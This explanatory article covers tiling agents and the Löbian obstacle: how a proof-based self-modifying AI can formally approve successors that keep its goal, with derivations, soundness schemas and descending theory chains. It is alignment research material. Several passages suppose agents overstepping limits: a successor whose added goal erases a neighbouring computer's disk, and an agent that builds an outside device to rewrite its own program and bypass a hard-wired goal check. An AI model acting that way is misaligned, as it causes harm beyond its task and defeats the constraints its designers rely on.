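# Tiling agents: how a proof-based agent can approve successors with the same goal

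## Self-modifying agents and the logic they reason in

In the theory of self-modifying AI, a tiling agent is one whose own rule for acting lets it build successors with the same goal and nearly the same design. The name refers to the repeating pattern in which one agent approves another much like itself, which can approve a third on the same grounds, and so on. Researchers study such agents in formal logic, where they can state the agent's rule and the reasoning behind each action exactly.

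An agent can pursue its goal by building a second agent or by rewriting its own program. Either may be its best option, but could also be a disaster, because whatever runs afterwards will follow its own program, which may not serve the goal. What must the agent know about the result before it goes ahead?

The agent has to decide whether to make a rewrite before seeing its effects, and often it cannot simulate them either. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), the mathematician Benja Fallenstein gave the extreme case of a young AI considering a rewrite whose effects will matter after the system has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. The young AI has nothing like the resources to simulate that future. The agent can instead use general reasoning to try to show that the new program will do only things that serve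 the goal, without predicting exactly what it will do.

### Where the problem comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in this form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (October 2013). Yudkowsky had announced a draft that June in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their original research was refined at workshops held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and in April 2013. The work drew on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI as good as people at AI research repeatedly improves itself. MIRI wanted the resulting system to have the goals its makers originally gave it.

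An agent that rewrites itself faces the same decision as one that builds a second machine. In both cases, a program selects another program that will act later, and must predict that program's behaviour from its design. Whether the old program keeps running makes little difference to that prediction. The theory therefore treats self-modification as a case of construction. The agent that decides is the parent, and the agent that results is the successor, even if the successor is only the parent's next version. Fallenstein and Nate Soares took the same view a year later in *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment.

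Exactly what counts as self-modification matters little to the theory. Some readers of Yudkowsky's announcement objected that any agent that takes in information is already modifying itself, and others asked why a calculator, whose memory changes with every keystroke, should not count. The difficulty arises because a parent has to form a view of what its successor will do, whereas a calculator never has to form a view of what it will do after the next keystroke.

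The successor is assumed to be similar to its parent, meaning that it keeps the same rule and goal, though it may be quicker or cleverer. One reason for this assumption is that many useful changes are small. An agent that has found a faster way to search for proofs wants to install it and leave everything else alone, including its mathematics and its goal. If the method of approval forced a large change at every step, such as a switch to a weaker set of axioms, each small improvement would come with a loss elsewhere. The other reason is that the successor may want to build a successor of its own. If it works by the same rule as its parent, the argument that justified the first step also justifies the next.

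The demand for proof, rather than good evidence, arises because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent probability ε of spoiling the goal, the chance that n rewrites all go well is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − nε when nε is small. For a billion rewrites to have a 99% chance of overall success, ε has to be about one in 100 billion, a figure that Fallenstein called sufficient, though not strictly necessary. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, everything derived from them is true, however many steps the derivation takes. Hardware can still fail, so Fallenstein proposed proving how a program behaves on an ideal computer, then using error correction and ordinary probability for the real one.

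Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, would have used martingales instead, statistical processes that can keep the total chance of failure bounded over very long runs. Fallenstein agreed that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but argued that most steps would still need extreme confidence. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 discussion between the two sides. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when the cases really are independent and alike. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel of such items, he would trust the next draw. But he doubted that the guarantees would still hold for a system that becomes far more capable, because it would no longer be drawing from the same barrel. Steinhardt replied that safety work should not rest entirely on formal theorem proving. He also doubted that a robust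 mind would follow a policy into catastrophe, even if that policy had worked ten thousand times. Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that using statistical methods for perception would by itself make an AI dangerous, since the AI could come to understand the limits of that component.

Yudkowsky and Fallenstein did not expect a real AI to find a proof that its actions will turn out well. Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a "toy model", and Yudkowsky described the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended the work by analogy with chess, arguing that a recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion, but that someone who cannot give even that recipe has not understood the game. One reader objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible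 models of a future AI, so work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that a precisely stated problem is valuable because people can check whether a solution works, and that he would count it as a success if someone listed five important properties the design lacks.

The work is best judged by that modest standard. The chess analogy gives a reason to worry if nobody can solve the idealised problem, but much less reason to think that a solution would work for real machines, and Yudkowsky admitted he could not be certain the analogy held. Fallenstein offered another reason to expect the problem to have some relevance to real machines. The obstacle belongs to a family of results about self-reference that includes Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments also cause problems for simple ways of reasoning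 with probabilities, so replacing proof with probability may not remove the obstacle.

### Theories, proofs and numbers

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A small example is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the step from one number to the next. A prime marks that step, so 0′ is one and 0″ is two. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′.

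A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. From the two axioms just given, a proof that one and one make two is short:

0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0″

A computer can check such a list in every theory discussed here, because each theory has a mechanical test for whether a given line is an axiom.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is Q plus the principle of induction, which says that if zero has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. For example, Q proves 0 + x = x for each particular number x, but does not prove the general claim that it holds for every x. PA proves the general claim by induction, since the equation holds for zero and, if it holds for x, it also holds for x′. The difference between proving each case and proving the general claim matters a good deal for agents that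 reason about their successors.

ZFC, the standard set theory, is far stronger than PA. Its objects are sets, and mathematicians rebuild the numbers inside it, with zero as the empty set and one as the set whose only member is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, ZFC is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. It proves everything PA proves about numbers and more, including that no contradiction follows from PA's axioms.

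Kurt Gödel coded formulas as numbers so that a theory of numbers could express statements about proofs. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 3. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 3, 1, which can be packed into the single number 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factoring 270 into primes recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way. The claim "n is the code of a proof of the formula with code m" then becomes a statement of arithmetic that can be checked by calculation, just as a statement about divisors can.

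Adding "there is a number n such that" to the front of that statement gives the provability predicate, written □. For a theory T and a formula φ, □T φ means that some number codes a proof of φ in T. We can write just □φ when the theory is clear. For example, □PA(0′ + 0′ = 0″) is a true statement of arithmetic because the short proof above has a code. PA also proves this statement, since the code can be computed and checked in PA. In general, if PA proves φ, then PA proves □PA φ.

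### What a theory can prove about itself

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Since 0 = 1 contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, the consistency of T is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T (¬□T(0 = 1)). This claim is a sentence about numbers, so one can ask whether T proves it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if T is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a machine can recognise, then T does not prove ¬□T(0 = 1), which expresses T's consistency. PA and ZFC both meet these conditions. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom creates a new theory that proves PA's consistency but not its own.

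The theorem concerns derivation within one given system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, so it does not make the consistency of PA unknowable. For many theories, there are good arguments for consistency from outside the system. A theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, as Schwarz points out in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The theorem matters when parent and successor reason in the same theory, because a claim the parent needs about the successor's theory is then also a claim about the parent's own theory.

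Consistency is a weak requirement, because a consistent theory can still be unsound, meaning that some of its theorems are false of the ordinary natural numbers. The standard example is PA with the added axiom □PA(0 = 1), which means "PA is inconsistent". If this theory were inconsistent, PA would prove the negation of the new axiom, which is the statement that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that statement, so the new theory is consistent. Its added axiom is nevertheless false, because PA is consistent. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would wrongly conclude that a computer searching for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will eventually find one, and it might plan accordingly.

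Models explain why a false axiom of this kind never leads to a contradiction. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with operations on them, in which all the axioms are true, and every consistent theory has at least one. The standard model of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In a model of PA plus "PA is inconsistent", some object has to satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". It cannot be an ordinary number because, for each ordinary number, the theory proves that it does not satisfy the formula. The object must therefore be larger than every ordinary number, and the "proof" it codes is not a real proof. Models with such extra objects are called nonstandard, and the axioms of PA do not rule them out.

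The harm an unsound theory can do depends on the form of the sentence it proves. A Π1 sentence has the form "every natural number passes a certain mechanical check". Examples are "every even number above two is the sum of two primes" and "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". An existential sentence has the form "some natural number passes the check", such as "some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors" or "some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

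A consistent theory that contains Q proves no false Π1 statements. If it proved one, some number would fail the check, and since the check is only a calculation, the theory would prove that too and so contradict itself. A consistent theory can still prove false existential statements, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does, because no finite amount of calculation refutes the claim that a suitable number turns up eventually. A theory that proves no false existential statements is called 1-consistent. In a world simple enough for a theory of numbers to describe, consistency is therefore enough to make a proof of "the valve never opens" reliable, but not a proof of "the valve opens at some point".

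For an agent that wants more than Π1 statements, the natural thing to ask of a theory is soundness. No single sentence of arithmetic expresses that all theorems of T are true, because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Logicians make do with a list, the soundness schema, which has one entry for each formula φ:

□T φ → φ

The list has an entry □T φ → φ for each sentence φ, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ holds. The entry for 0 = 1 amounts to the consistency of T, so Gödel's theorem already shows that T cannot prove the whole list. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □T φ → φ only if T proves φ itself. His theorem holds under much the same conditions as Gödel's, and it answered a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability.

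The consequence for the schema takes two lines:

1. Suppose T proves □T φ → φ for every φ. Then in particular T proves □T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T thus proves the entry for φ only if it already proves φ, in which case the entry adds nothing. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that one and one make two, then one and one make two" only because it proves that one and one make two. Every entry for PA is still true, and ZFC proves them all. A stronger theory can prove the schema for a weaker one, which is why later work turned to sequences of theories.

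Fallenstein's toy agent shows how this limits a parent. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It considers a new version of itself that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory T. The agent can establish that the new version will take only actions it has proved good in T. To approve the rewrite, it must conclude that those actions will in fact be good, including actions it has not foreseen and whose proofs it has not read. If it had a particular proof, it could check it and accept the result. But it cannot assume in advance that all such proofs are reliable, because that assumption is the soundness schema for T, which T does not prove. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that argues this way cannot approve the new version even if it is exactly as reliable as the old one.

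## How a parent agent approves a successor in the 2013 formalism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote out the parent's reasoning as a formal derivation, so it is possible to find the exact line where the parent needs an axiom it cannot have. They start from a goal G, the set of outcomes that an agent wants. An outcome either belongs to G or does not, with no degrees of success. Each agent also has a criterion of action, the condition it must prove about an action before taking it. The simplest criterion is that the action leads to the goal:

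do(b) → G

Here b is an action available to the agent, and do(b) is the statement that the agent takes it. The agent looks for a proof of this formula in its theory T. If it finds one for some action, it can take that action. Otherwise it does nothing, and the result is the null outcome, ∅, which is harmless by assumption.

For example, suppose an agent controls two registers, which are small storage cells in a computer. It earns $20 for filling them with two numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12 (outcome G), gets $0 for leaving them alone (outcome ∅), and loses $1000 for filling them with anything else. The only numbers that work are 2 and 6. T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the agent can prove that writing 2 and 6 leads to G. It won't write 3 and 5, which sum to 8 but multiply to 15, unless T proves something false. With these payoffs, a guess would have to be right more than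 98% of the time to be worth making, while an agent that requires a proof and finds none only misses out on $20.

### The derivation

Suppose that a parent could build this agent instead of filling the registers itself. Let "build" stand for the statement that it does so, and do(b) for the statement that the successor takes action b. The parent's argument has five lines:

1. build → for every b, if do(b), then □T(do(b) → G)
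2. for every b, if □T(do(b) → G), then do(b) → G
3. build → for every b, if do(b), then G
4. build → if the successor takes no action, then ∅
5. build → (∅ or G)

The parent gets line 1 by inspecting the successor's design. It might verify that the circuit that writes to the registers stays off until a proof checker has accepted a proof of the required formula. The parent doesn't need to know which proof the checker will accept. Line 2 is the soundness schema for T, applied to formulas of the form do(b) → G.

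For line 3, suppose that the successor takes some action b. T proves that b leads to G (line 1), so b does lead to G (line 2), and since the successor has taken b, G holds. Line 4 covers a successor that finds no proof. The parent can also establish it from the design, because registers keep their values unless something writes to them. Line 5 follows because the successor either acts or does not.

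The conclusion is weaker than the successor's own criterion, which was G alone. To prove "build → G", the parent would have to prove in advance that the successor's search will succeed. This is easy with two small numbers, but only because the parent can find them itself. On a hard problem, the successor may run out of time, so a parent that required proof of success would reject nearly every successor worth building. The parent's criterion for its own actions must therefore be "∅ or G".

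A grandparent that considers building the parent can now repeat the same five lines. It inspects the parent and finds that the parent acts only on a proof of "∅ or G". By the soundness schema, such a proof implies that ∅ or G will hold, and if the parent doesn't act, the result is again ∅. The grandparent therefore concludes "∅, or else ∅ or G", which simplifies to "∅ or G". The criterion weakens once, at the first step up from an agent that demands G, and then stays the same for all earlier generations. If the last agent in the line also uses "∅ or G", every agent has the same criterion, as tiling requires.

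An agent with this criterion may be of little use, because a parent can satisfy it by building a machine that never does anything, or by switching itself off, provided that the result counts as ∅. The criterion rules out the $1000 loss, but this protection depends on inaction being harmless, as it is with the registers. Inaction would do harm if the agent ran the pumps that keep a mine from flooding. Later designs replace ∅ with a default policy, and the agent's choice must do at least as well as that policy.

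### Why the successor's actions stay inside quantifiers

The derivation never names a particular action of the successor. It refers to the successor's actions only through the quantifier "for every b". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imposed this as a formal constraint and called it the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, justifies the principle on the grounds that an agent that could predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

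In the register example, a parent that can prove "the successor will write 2 and 6" has solved the puzzle and could write the numbers itself. A parent that needs help should prove something more abstract, such as "whatever pair the successor writes will sum to 8 and multiply to 12". Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares this parent to the people who built Deep Blue. They could not work out its moves in advance, but they had good reason to expect moves that would help it win, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations of a game.

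The argument from intelligence supports a slightly weaker rule than the formal one. A weak chess player can often predict one of a grandmaster's moves, such as the recapture of a queen, but not the whole game. So a parent could know some of its successor's actions and still need the successor. The stricter rule loses little, however, because an argument that covers every possible action also covers the predictable ones.

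The Vingean principle also explains why the parent needs the soundness schema at all. If the successor had only three possible actions, the parent could take them one at a time and prove in its own theory that each leads to ∅ or G. It would never have to rely on the successor's proofs. When the parent has no such list, it needs a general claim about whatever T may prove. The schema must therefore have a form that allows a variable:

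for every number n, if □T φ(n), then φ(n)

Here φ(n) is a formula about the number n, which can encode an action. There is still one axiom per formula, but each axiom now covers infinitely many cases.

Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, violates the Vingean principle. They considered proof the best formal model then available for abstract reasoning about a successor.

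### Where the Löbian obstacle enters

For the successor to be nearly a copy of its parent, the parent should also carry out the derivation in T. Line 2 then requires T to prove instances of its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the parent can therefore rely on the successor's proof about an action only if T already proves the same thing about that action.

The difficulty appears even in the arithmetic of the registers. Suppose a simplified successor writes x and y only after T has proved that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. To approve it, the parent must rule out the successor writing 3 and 5 because T proved that 3 × 5 = 12. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so a proof that it is 12 would make T inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent T would prove every statement, including 3 × 5 = 12. The claim "T does not prove 3 × 5 = 12" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of T, which T cannot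 prove.

The obstacle would not arise here if the successor multiplied the two numbers and wrote them only when the result was 12, because the parent could verify this in T without any claim about proofs. The obstacle applies to successors that act on proofs, which an agent needs when no finite calculation settles whether an action is good. Multiplication cannot show, for example, that a valve will never open.

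Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) presents the same difficulty with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. Both reason in the same system S, and the machine is allowed to perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is provable in S, but it cannot infer A from this. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. Sometimes it cannot do the check, because the proof of A might be astronomically long even though a short argument shows that it exists.

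In both of these cases, Weaver noted, the designer could simply change the rules so that "A is provable" permits whatever A permits. General claims are harder. Suppose that the machine needs "A(n) for every n" and has shown that, for every n, S proves A(n). One might hope to design S so that the general claim always follows. Weaver showed that no consistent theory with a mechanical test for its axioms can have this property if it contains PA:

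1. Let A(n) say that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S.
2. For any n, if n is not such a code, a calculation confirms it, so S proves A(n).
3. If n is such a code, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).
4. This argument works inside S, so S proves that every A(n) is provable.
5. If S could go on to "A(n) for every n", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

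A parent can learn by inspecting its successor that every action the successor takes has a proof of safety, but it still cannot conclude that every such action is safe.

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects the whole problem. It argues that an agent that acts on conclusions reached in some logic must already believe the logic is sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. The logic cannot prove its own soundness, so the agent holds this belief outside the logic. According to the post, the agent can then apply the belief to proofs from any source, including other agents, which removes the obstacle.

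This seems a fair description of how a person comes to trust a proof checker, but it doesn't help the agents of the 2013 formalism. They act only on a proof in a specified theory, so a belief held outside that theory has no effect on what they do. A designer could change this criterion so that the belief counts, but that amounts to adding the soundness schema for T to the axioms the agent acts on. The agent would then reason in a stronger theory than T, and so would a successor of the same design. To approve that successor, the parent would need a soundness schema for the stronger theory.

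### Counting down through stronger theories

The obstacle does not rule out a parent that reasons in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 plus the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If the parent reasons in T+1 and its successor reasons in T, line 2 of the derivation is an axiom of the parent's theory, and the remaining steps follow.

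In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares gave the example of an agent at level 7 of such a list, with ZFC at level 0. The agent can rewrite itself into a version at level 6, which can rewrite itself into a version at level 5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in plain ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite by this argument. The only problem is that the levels run out, since all the theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one.

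An agent could start at level one billion, since a short definition covers the whole list of levels, but it can still run out of levels quickly. Fallenstein and Soares treated a decision to change nothing as a special case of self-modification, in which the agent rewrites itself into an identical agent. If every decision uses up a level, an agent that makes a million decisions a second gets through a billion levels in less than 17 minutes.

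Each step down also reduces what an agent can prove, as the hydra game shows. A hydra is a finite branching tree whose tips are heads. A player cuts off one head at a time, and after each cut the hydra may grow many new copies of the part of the tree near the missing head. The player always kills the hydra eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA proves this for hydras of each particular height, but it does not prove the general statement that every hydra dies. PA does prove that each of these separate cases is provable in PA. A parent at PA+1 can go from there to the general statement by using the soundness schema for PA, in the form that allows a variable. Its successor at PA cannot prove the general statement, so it could not take a useful action that depended on that fact, even if the successor were otherwise the better machine.

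Starting at an infinite level doesn't let the chain of successors continue forever either. The theory T+ω contains every T+n for finite n, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, the first position after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite ones. A parent at T+ω can approve a successor at level one billion, or at any other finite level, but the successor then has only that many levels left. A higher starting level only delays the end. From ω + 5, the chain can step down five times to ω, but the next step takes it to a finite level. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain must end whatever level it starts from.

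### Relaxing the criterion

Another idea is to leave the theory alone and ask less of the agent. Let Safe(b) stand for "if the agent takes b, then ∅ or G". People who trust T would be content with a proof in T that Safe(b) holds. They would also be content with a proof that such a proof exists, or a proof that there is a proof that such a proof exists. The agent could therefore have permission to act if it can show that b is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. Writing □² for □□, □³ for □□□ and so forth, the relaxed criterion is:

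Safe(b), or there is a number k such that □ᵏ Safe(b)

Suppose that parent and successor both use this criterion. The parent finds by inspection that whenever the successor takes b, T proves this statement about b. The criterion allows any number of □s, but the extra one still causes a problem, because the parent knows only that T proves "Safe(b), or some k will do". To satisfy its own criterion, the parent has to show that Safe(b) is true or that some k will do. It can't derive either from the provable statement without once again assuming the soundness schema for T, that whatever T proves is true. Without that assumption, k might be one of the nonstandard objects that satisfy a false existential statement in an unsound theory.

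Weaver described a small case of the same failure, in a formulation he credited to Cameron Freer. A machine may act once it proves any statement on a list: A, "A is provable", "it is provable that A is provable", and so on. Suppose it proves "A, or A is provable". It still may not act, because it has proved neither half and the combined statement is not on the list.

A designer might try to repair this by making the criterion refer to itself, so that an action passes if it is safe or if T proves that it passes:

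Pass(b) ↔ (Safe(b) or □ Pass(b))

The agent would now have permission to do anything. The definition implies that if T proves Pass(b), then Pass(b) holds. T proves this implication, "□ Pass(b) → Pass(b)", so by Löb's theorem T proves Pass(b). The argument doesn't use Safe(b). In the register example, the agent could write 3 and 5 and lose the $1000.

Weaver's own remedy was to add a predicate "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. He gave it axioms weak enough to avoid contradiction. One may infer that A is assertible from A, but not the reverse, and the law that every statement is either true or false does not apply to statements about assertibility. The extended system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. A machine that may act on assertible sentences can therefore use its assistant's report. It can also act on "A, or A is provable", since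 A is assertible in either case. Weaver proved that if S is sound, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But this guarantee comes from outside the system, so the machine still cannot infer A when it learns that A is assertible.

*Working through a small tiling result* is a later attempt that also changes what the agent has to prove. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. The goal is for every chain of successors to keep accepting the chocolate. In the first version, a program is good if every chain starting with it does so, and the agent accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good. This agent cannot accept a copy of itself, because it would have to show that T never proves a chocolate-refusing program to be good, which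 again amounts to proving that T is consistent.

In the second version, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. The agent accepts exactly those programs that T proves good. To approve a copy of itself, it must show that whenever the copy accepts a program, T proves that program good. This follows directly from the copy's rule for accepting programs. The self-reference is harmless here because a program must also accept the chocolate to be good.

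The post describes the method as brittle. For instance, the agent rejects a successor that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists. A more basic limitation is that the agent shows only that each later program will come with a proof. To conclude that the programs will accept the chocolate, someone has to assume from outside that T is sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had considered a very similar criterion, in which an agent's outward actions must lead to the goal and its changes to itself must produce an agent that acts only on proofs that the same criterion is met. They agreed that this avoids the obstacle, but objected that an agent is part of the world, so the two kinds of action can't be firmly separated. An agent barred from changing its own program in some way could build an outside device that makes the change for it. In the chocolate problem, the two kinds are distinguished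 in advance because it has a separate question for each, which makes it easier than the problem they wanted to solve.

### What happens when the successor has sensors

In the derivation so far, the successor has no information that its parent lacks. It may find proofs that its parent did not, but it starts from the same axioms. Most agents worth building will also make observations after their parents build them.

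Suppose that the numbers in the registers must still multiply to 12, but that their sum must match a dial that only the successor will see. The right numbers are 3 and 4 if the dial shows 7, 2 and 6 if it shows 8, and 1 and 12 if it shows 13. The successor reads 7, adds "the dial shows 7" to its axioms and proves that writing 3 and 4 leads to G, which T alone does not prove. The parent's soundness schema covers only proofs in T. The successor has acted on a proof that also uses an axiom the parent has never seen, so line 2 no longer applies.

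Yudkowsky and Herreshoff first put the reading into the criterion itself. When its sensors are in state s, the successor may take b only if T proves:

(the sensors are in state s, and do(b)) → (∅ or G)

The successor again uses only T, and the parent can approve it by checking every possible combination of sensor states. This is easy for one dial with three readings. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional on-off sensor, so 30 of them have more than a billion. It seems wrong that a parent should have to do so much more work just because its successor has more sensors. The parent should be able to argue that the successor accepts a reading only when it is correct, and that valid reasoning from correct information cannot lead to a false conclusion.

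To make that argument formally, the parent has to talk about truth in general, because it doesn't know which readings will arrive. Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. But set theory can treat a model as a set and define what it means for a sentence to be true in that model. The definition goes from simple sentences to complex ones. For example, "A and B" is true in a model if A and B are both true in it, and the other logical words have similar clauses.

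The paper uses a set τ, for "territory", which represents the successor's environment. The notation τ ⊨ φ means that φ is true in τ. The parent now has to prove:

build → for every sentence φ, if τ ⊨ "the successor proves φ", then τ ⊨ φ

The quotation marks matter because the parent reasons about both a sentence inside the successor and the state of the world that the sentence describes. In the dial example, the parent needs to know that the sentence "the dial shows 7" appears in the successor only when the dial in τ shows 7.

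With this, the parent can approve the successor without listing the readings:

1. The axioms that the successor starts with are true in τ.
2. The successor adds a sensor reading to its axioms only if the reading is true in τ.
3. The rules of logic never lead from sentences that are true in a model to one that is false in it.
4. Everything the successor proves is therefore true in τ, including its proof that its action leads to ∅ or G.

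A single proof in set theory shows that the rules of logic preserve truth in every model. But the parent has to inspect the hardware to establish the claim about sensor readings. If the dial can stick at 7, that claim is false and the parent's conclusion no longer follows, however carefully the successor reasons.

This argument requires the parent to reason in a much stronger theory, ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), although its successor may use simple arithmetic. To approve the parent in the same way, a grandparent needs a model in which the axioms of ZF are true. ZF cannot prove that such a model exists, since that would prove its own consistency, so the grandparent has to reason in ZF+1 and the great-grandparent in ZF+2. With sensors, the chain is therefore finite again, though it starts from a higher level. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that Fallenstein's technique for keeping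 such a chain from ending would probably work here too, but they did not write out a proof.

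## Preserving a goal and preserving trust

Every agent in these finite chains has the same goal. An agent that starts at T+3 and rewrites itself three times still wants the registers to hold 2 and 6, and it still needs a proof before it writes anything. But each rewrite reduces its ability to approve further changes.

In a line of agents where each builds the next, agent i has goal Gᵢ and reasons in theory Tᵢ. The line preserves the goal if Gᵢ₊₁ = Gᵢ for every i. It preserves trust if each successor can approve its own successors on grounds as strong as its parent had for approving it. In the 2013 formalism, those grounds are the soundness schema for the successor's theory, so Tᵢ₊₁ has to prove as much about Tᵢ₊₂ as Tᵢ proves about Tᵢ₊₁. The goal is the G in formulas such as do(b) → G, and trust depends on the theories in which the agents prove those formulas.

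The last agent in the chain from T+3 rejects even a copy of itself whose only change is a faster proof search. But it still writes to the registers only when it has a proof, so its lack of trust in successors prevents further improvement without changing the goal.

The LessWrong forum's entry *Tiling agents* conflates preserving a goal with preserving trust. It bases an agent's trust that its successors will keep similar goals on a proof that the successors' conclusions will be true. But a successor whose conclusions are all true can still use them to pursue a different goal.

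### Extra demands on the goal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a successor whose goal is "G and B", where B is an arbitrary extra demand that they called a barnacle. Suppose that the parent fully trusts the successor's proofs, because the successor reasons in T and the parent in T+1. The parent can approve it as follows:

1. build → for every b, if do(b), then □T(do(b) → (G and B))
2. build → for every b, if do(b), then G and B
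3. build → for every b, if do(b), then G
4. build → (∅ or G)

Line 2 uses the soundness schema for T, and line 3 drops B. Line 4 adds the case in which the successor does nothing. The parent doesn't have to want B or know why it is there.

Some barnacles are harmless, such as a requirement that the larger number go in the second register. Others can keep the successor from achieving G. If B requires a printer next to the registers to print the prime factors of a certain thousand-digit number, the successor may search for years without finding an action that it can prove will achieve both B and G. It could have achieved G immediately by writing 2 and 6, but it leaves the registers alone. If B requires both numbers in the registers to be odd, no action can satisfy both B and G, so the successor will never write anything. The parent's proof is valid in each case, since G holds whenever the successor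 acts, but G may go unachieved because the successor doesn't act, even when achieving it would be easy.

A barnacle, such as the added demand B, is also hard to remove. The successor with goal "G and B" must show that anything it builds will lead to ∅ or to both G and B. If it considers an agent with the original goal G, it can conclude only "∅ or G", so it rejects that agent. Later generations can narrow the goal further by adding their own demands, each of which leaves fewer outcomes that count as success. The criterion doesn't allow a goal to widen, because an agent with goal G would reject a successor with goal "G or B", which might bring about B without G.

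This happens because a proof that an action leads to G rules out only outcomes in which G fails. If B required the successor to erase the disk of the computer next door, the four lines would still hold unchanged, since G concerns only the two registers. A designer could add to G that the disk must stay intact, but would have to anticipate every such B. The parent also doesn't rank a success with an erased disk below one with an intact disk, because G has no degrees of success.

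### Hard-wiring the goal

The obvious remedy is to make G a permanent part of the program. The parent could still take outward actions on a proof of "∅ or G", but to modify itself it would also need the new version to contain G, symbol for symbol, as its goal. A successor that aims at "G and B" would fail this test.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that the same symbols have the same effect only if the rest of the system reads them in the same way. Suppose the goal mentions "register 1" and "register 2", and a separate table links these names to the hardware. A rewrite could keep the goal but change the table so that the names refer to two unused memory cells. The new version would then put 2 and 6 in the wrong place. The parent's proof about outcomes would catch the error if the new version used the real registers as scratch space and lost $1000, but not if it left them alone, since leaving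 them alone counts as ∅. A designer could also protect the table, and then the code that reads it, but each added protection leaves less of the program open to improvement.

Their objection about outside devices applies here too. Building a machine that installs a new program on the agent's disk overnight is an outward action, so it needs only a proof of "∅ or G". A program with a barnacle passes that test. To close this gap, the designer would have to apply the stricter rule to every action that eventually changes the agent or produces another one, and that would require a way to recognise agents in the outside world.

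Readers of Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) tried an even stricter rule. The post describes a game in which a program sees the source code of its proposed replacement. The program can hand over control and double its score, stop and keep what it has, or self-destruct and lose everything. The stricter rule lets a program with access to its own source code hand over control only to replacements it can prove equivalent to itself. Such a replacement makes the same choices the program would, so the program doesn't have to rely on the replacement's proofs. The rule permits faster or more compact versions, but not versions that would make better choices.

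Yudkowsky objected that if the agent built a copy of itself out of transistors, the copy would not get the special treatment that a rewrite gets, even though it would run the same program. He wanted a uniform rule under which the agent would judge all its actions, including rewrites, by their predicted consequences.

The split criterion that he and Herreshoff considered does avoid the Löbian obstacle, at the cost of this uniform treatment. Write OK(b) for "action b is acceptable". The criterion has one clause for each kind of action:

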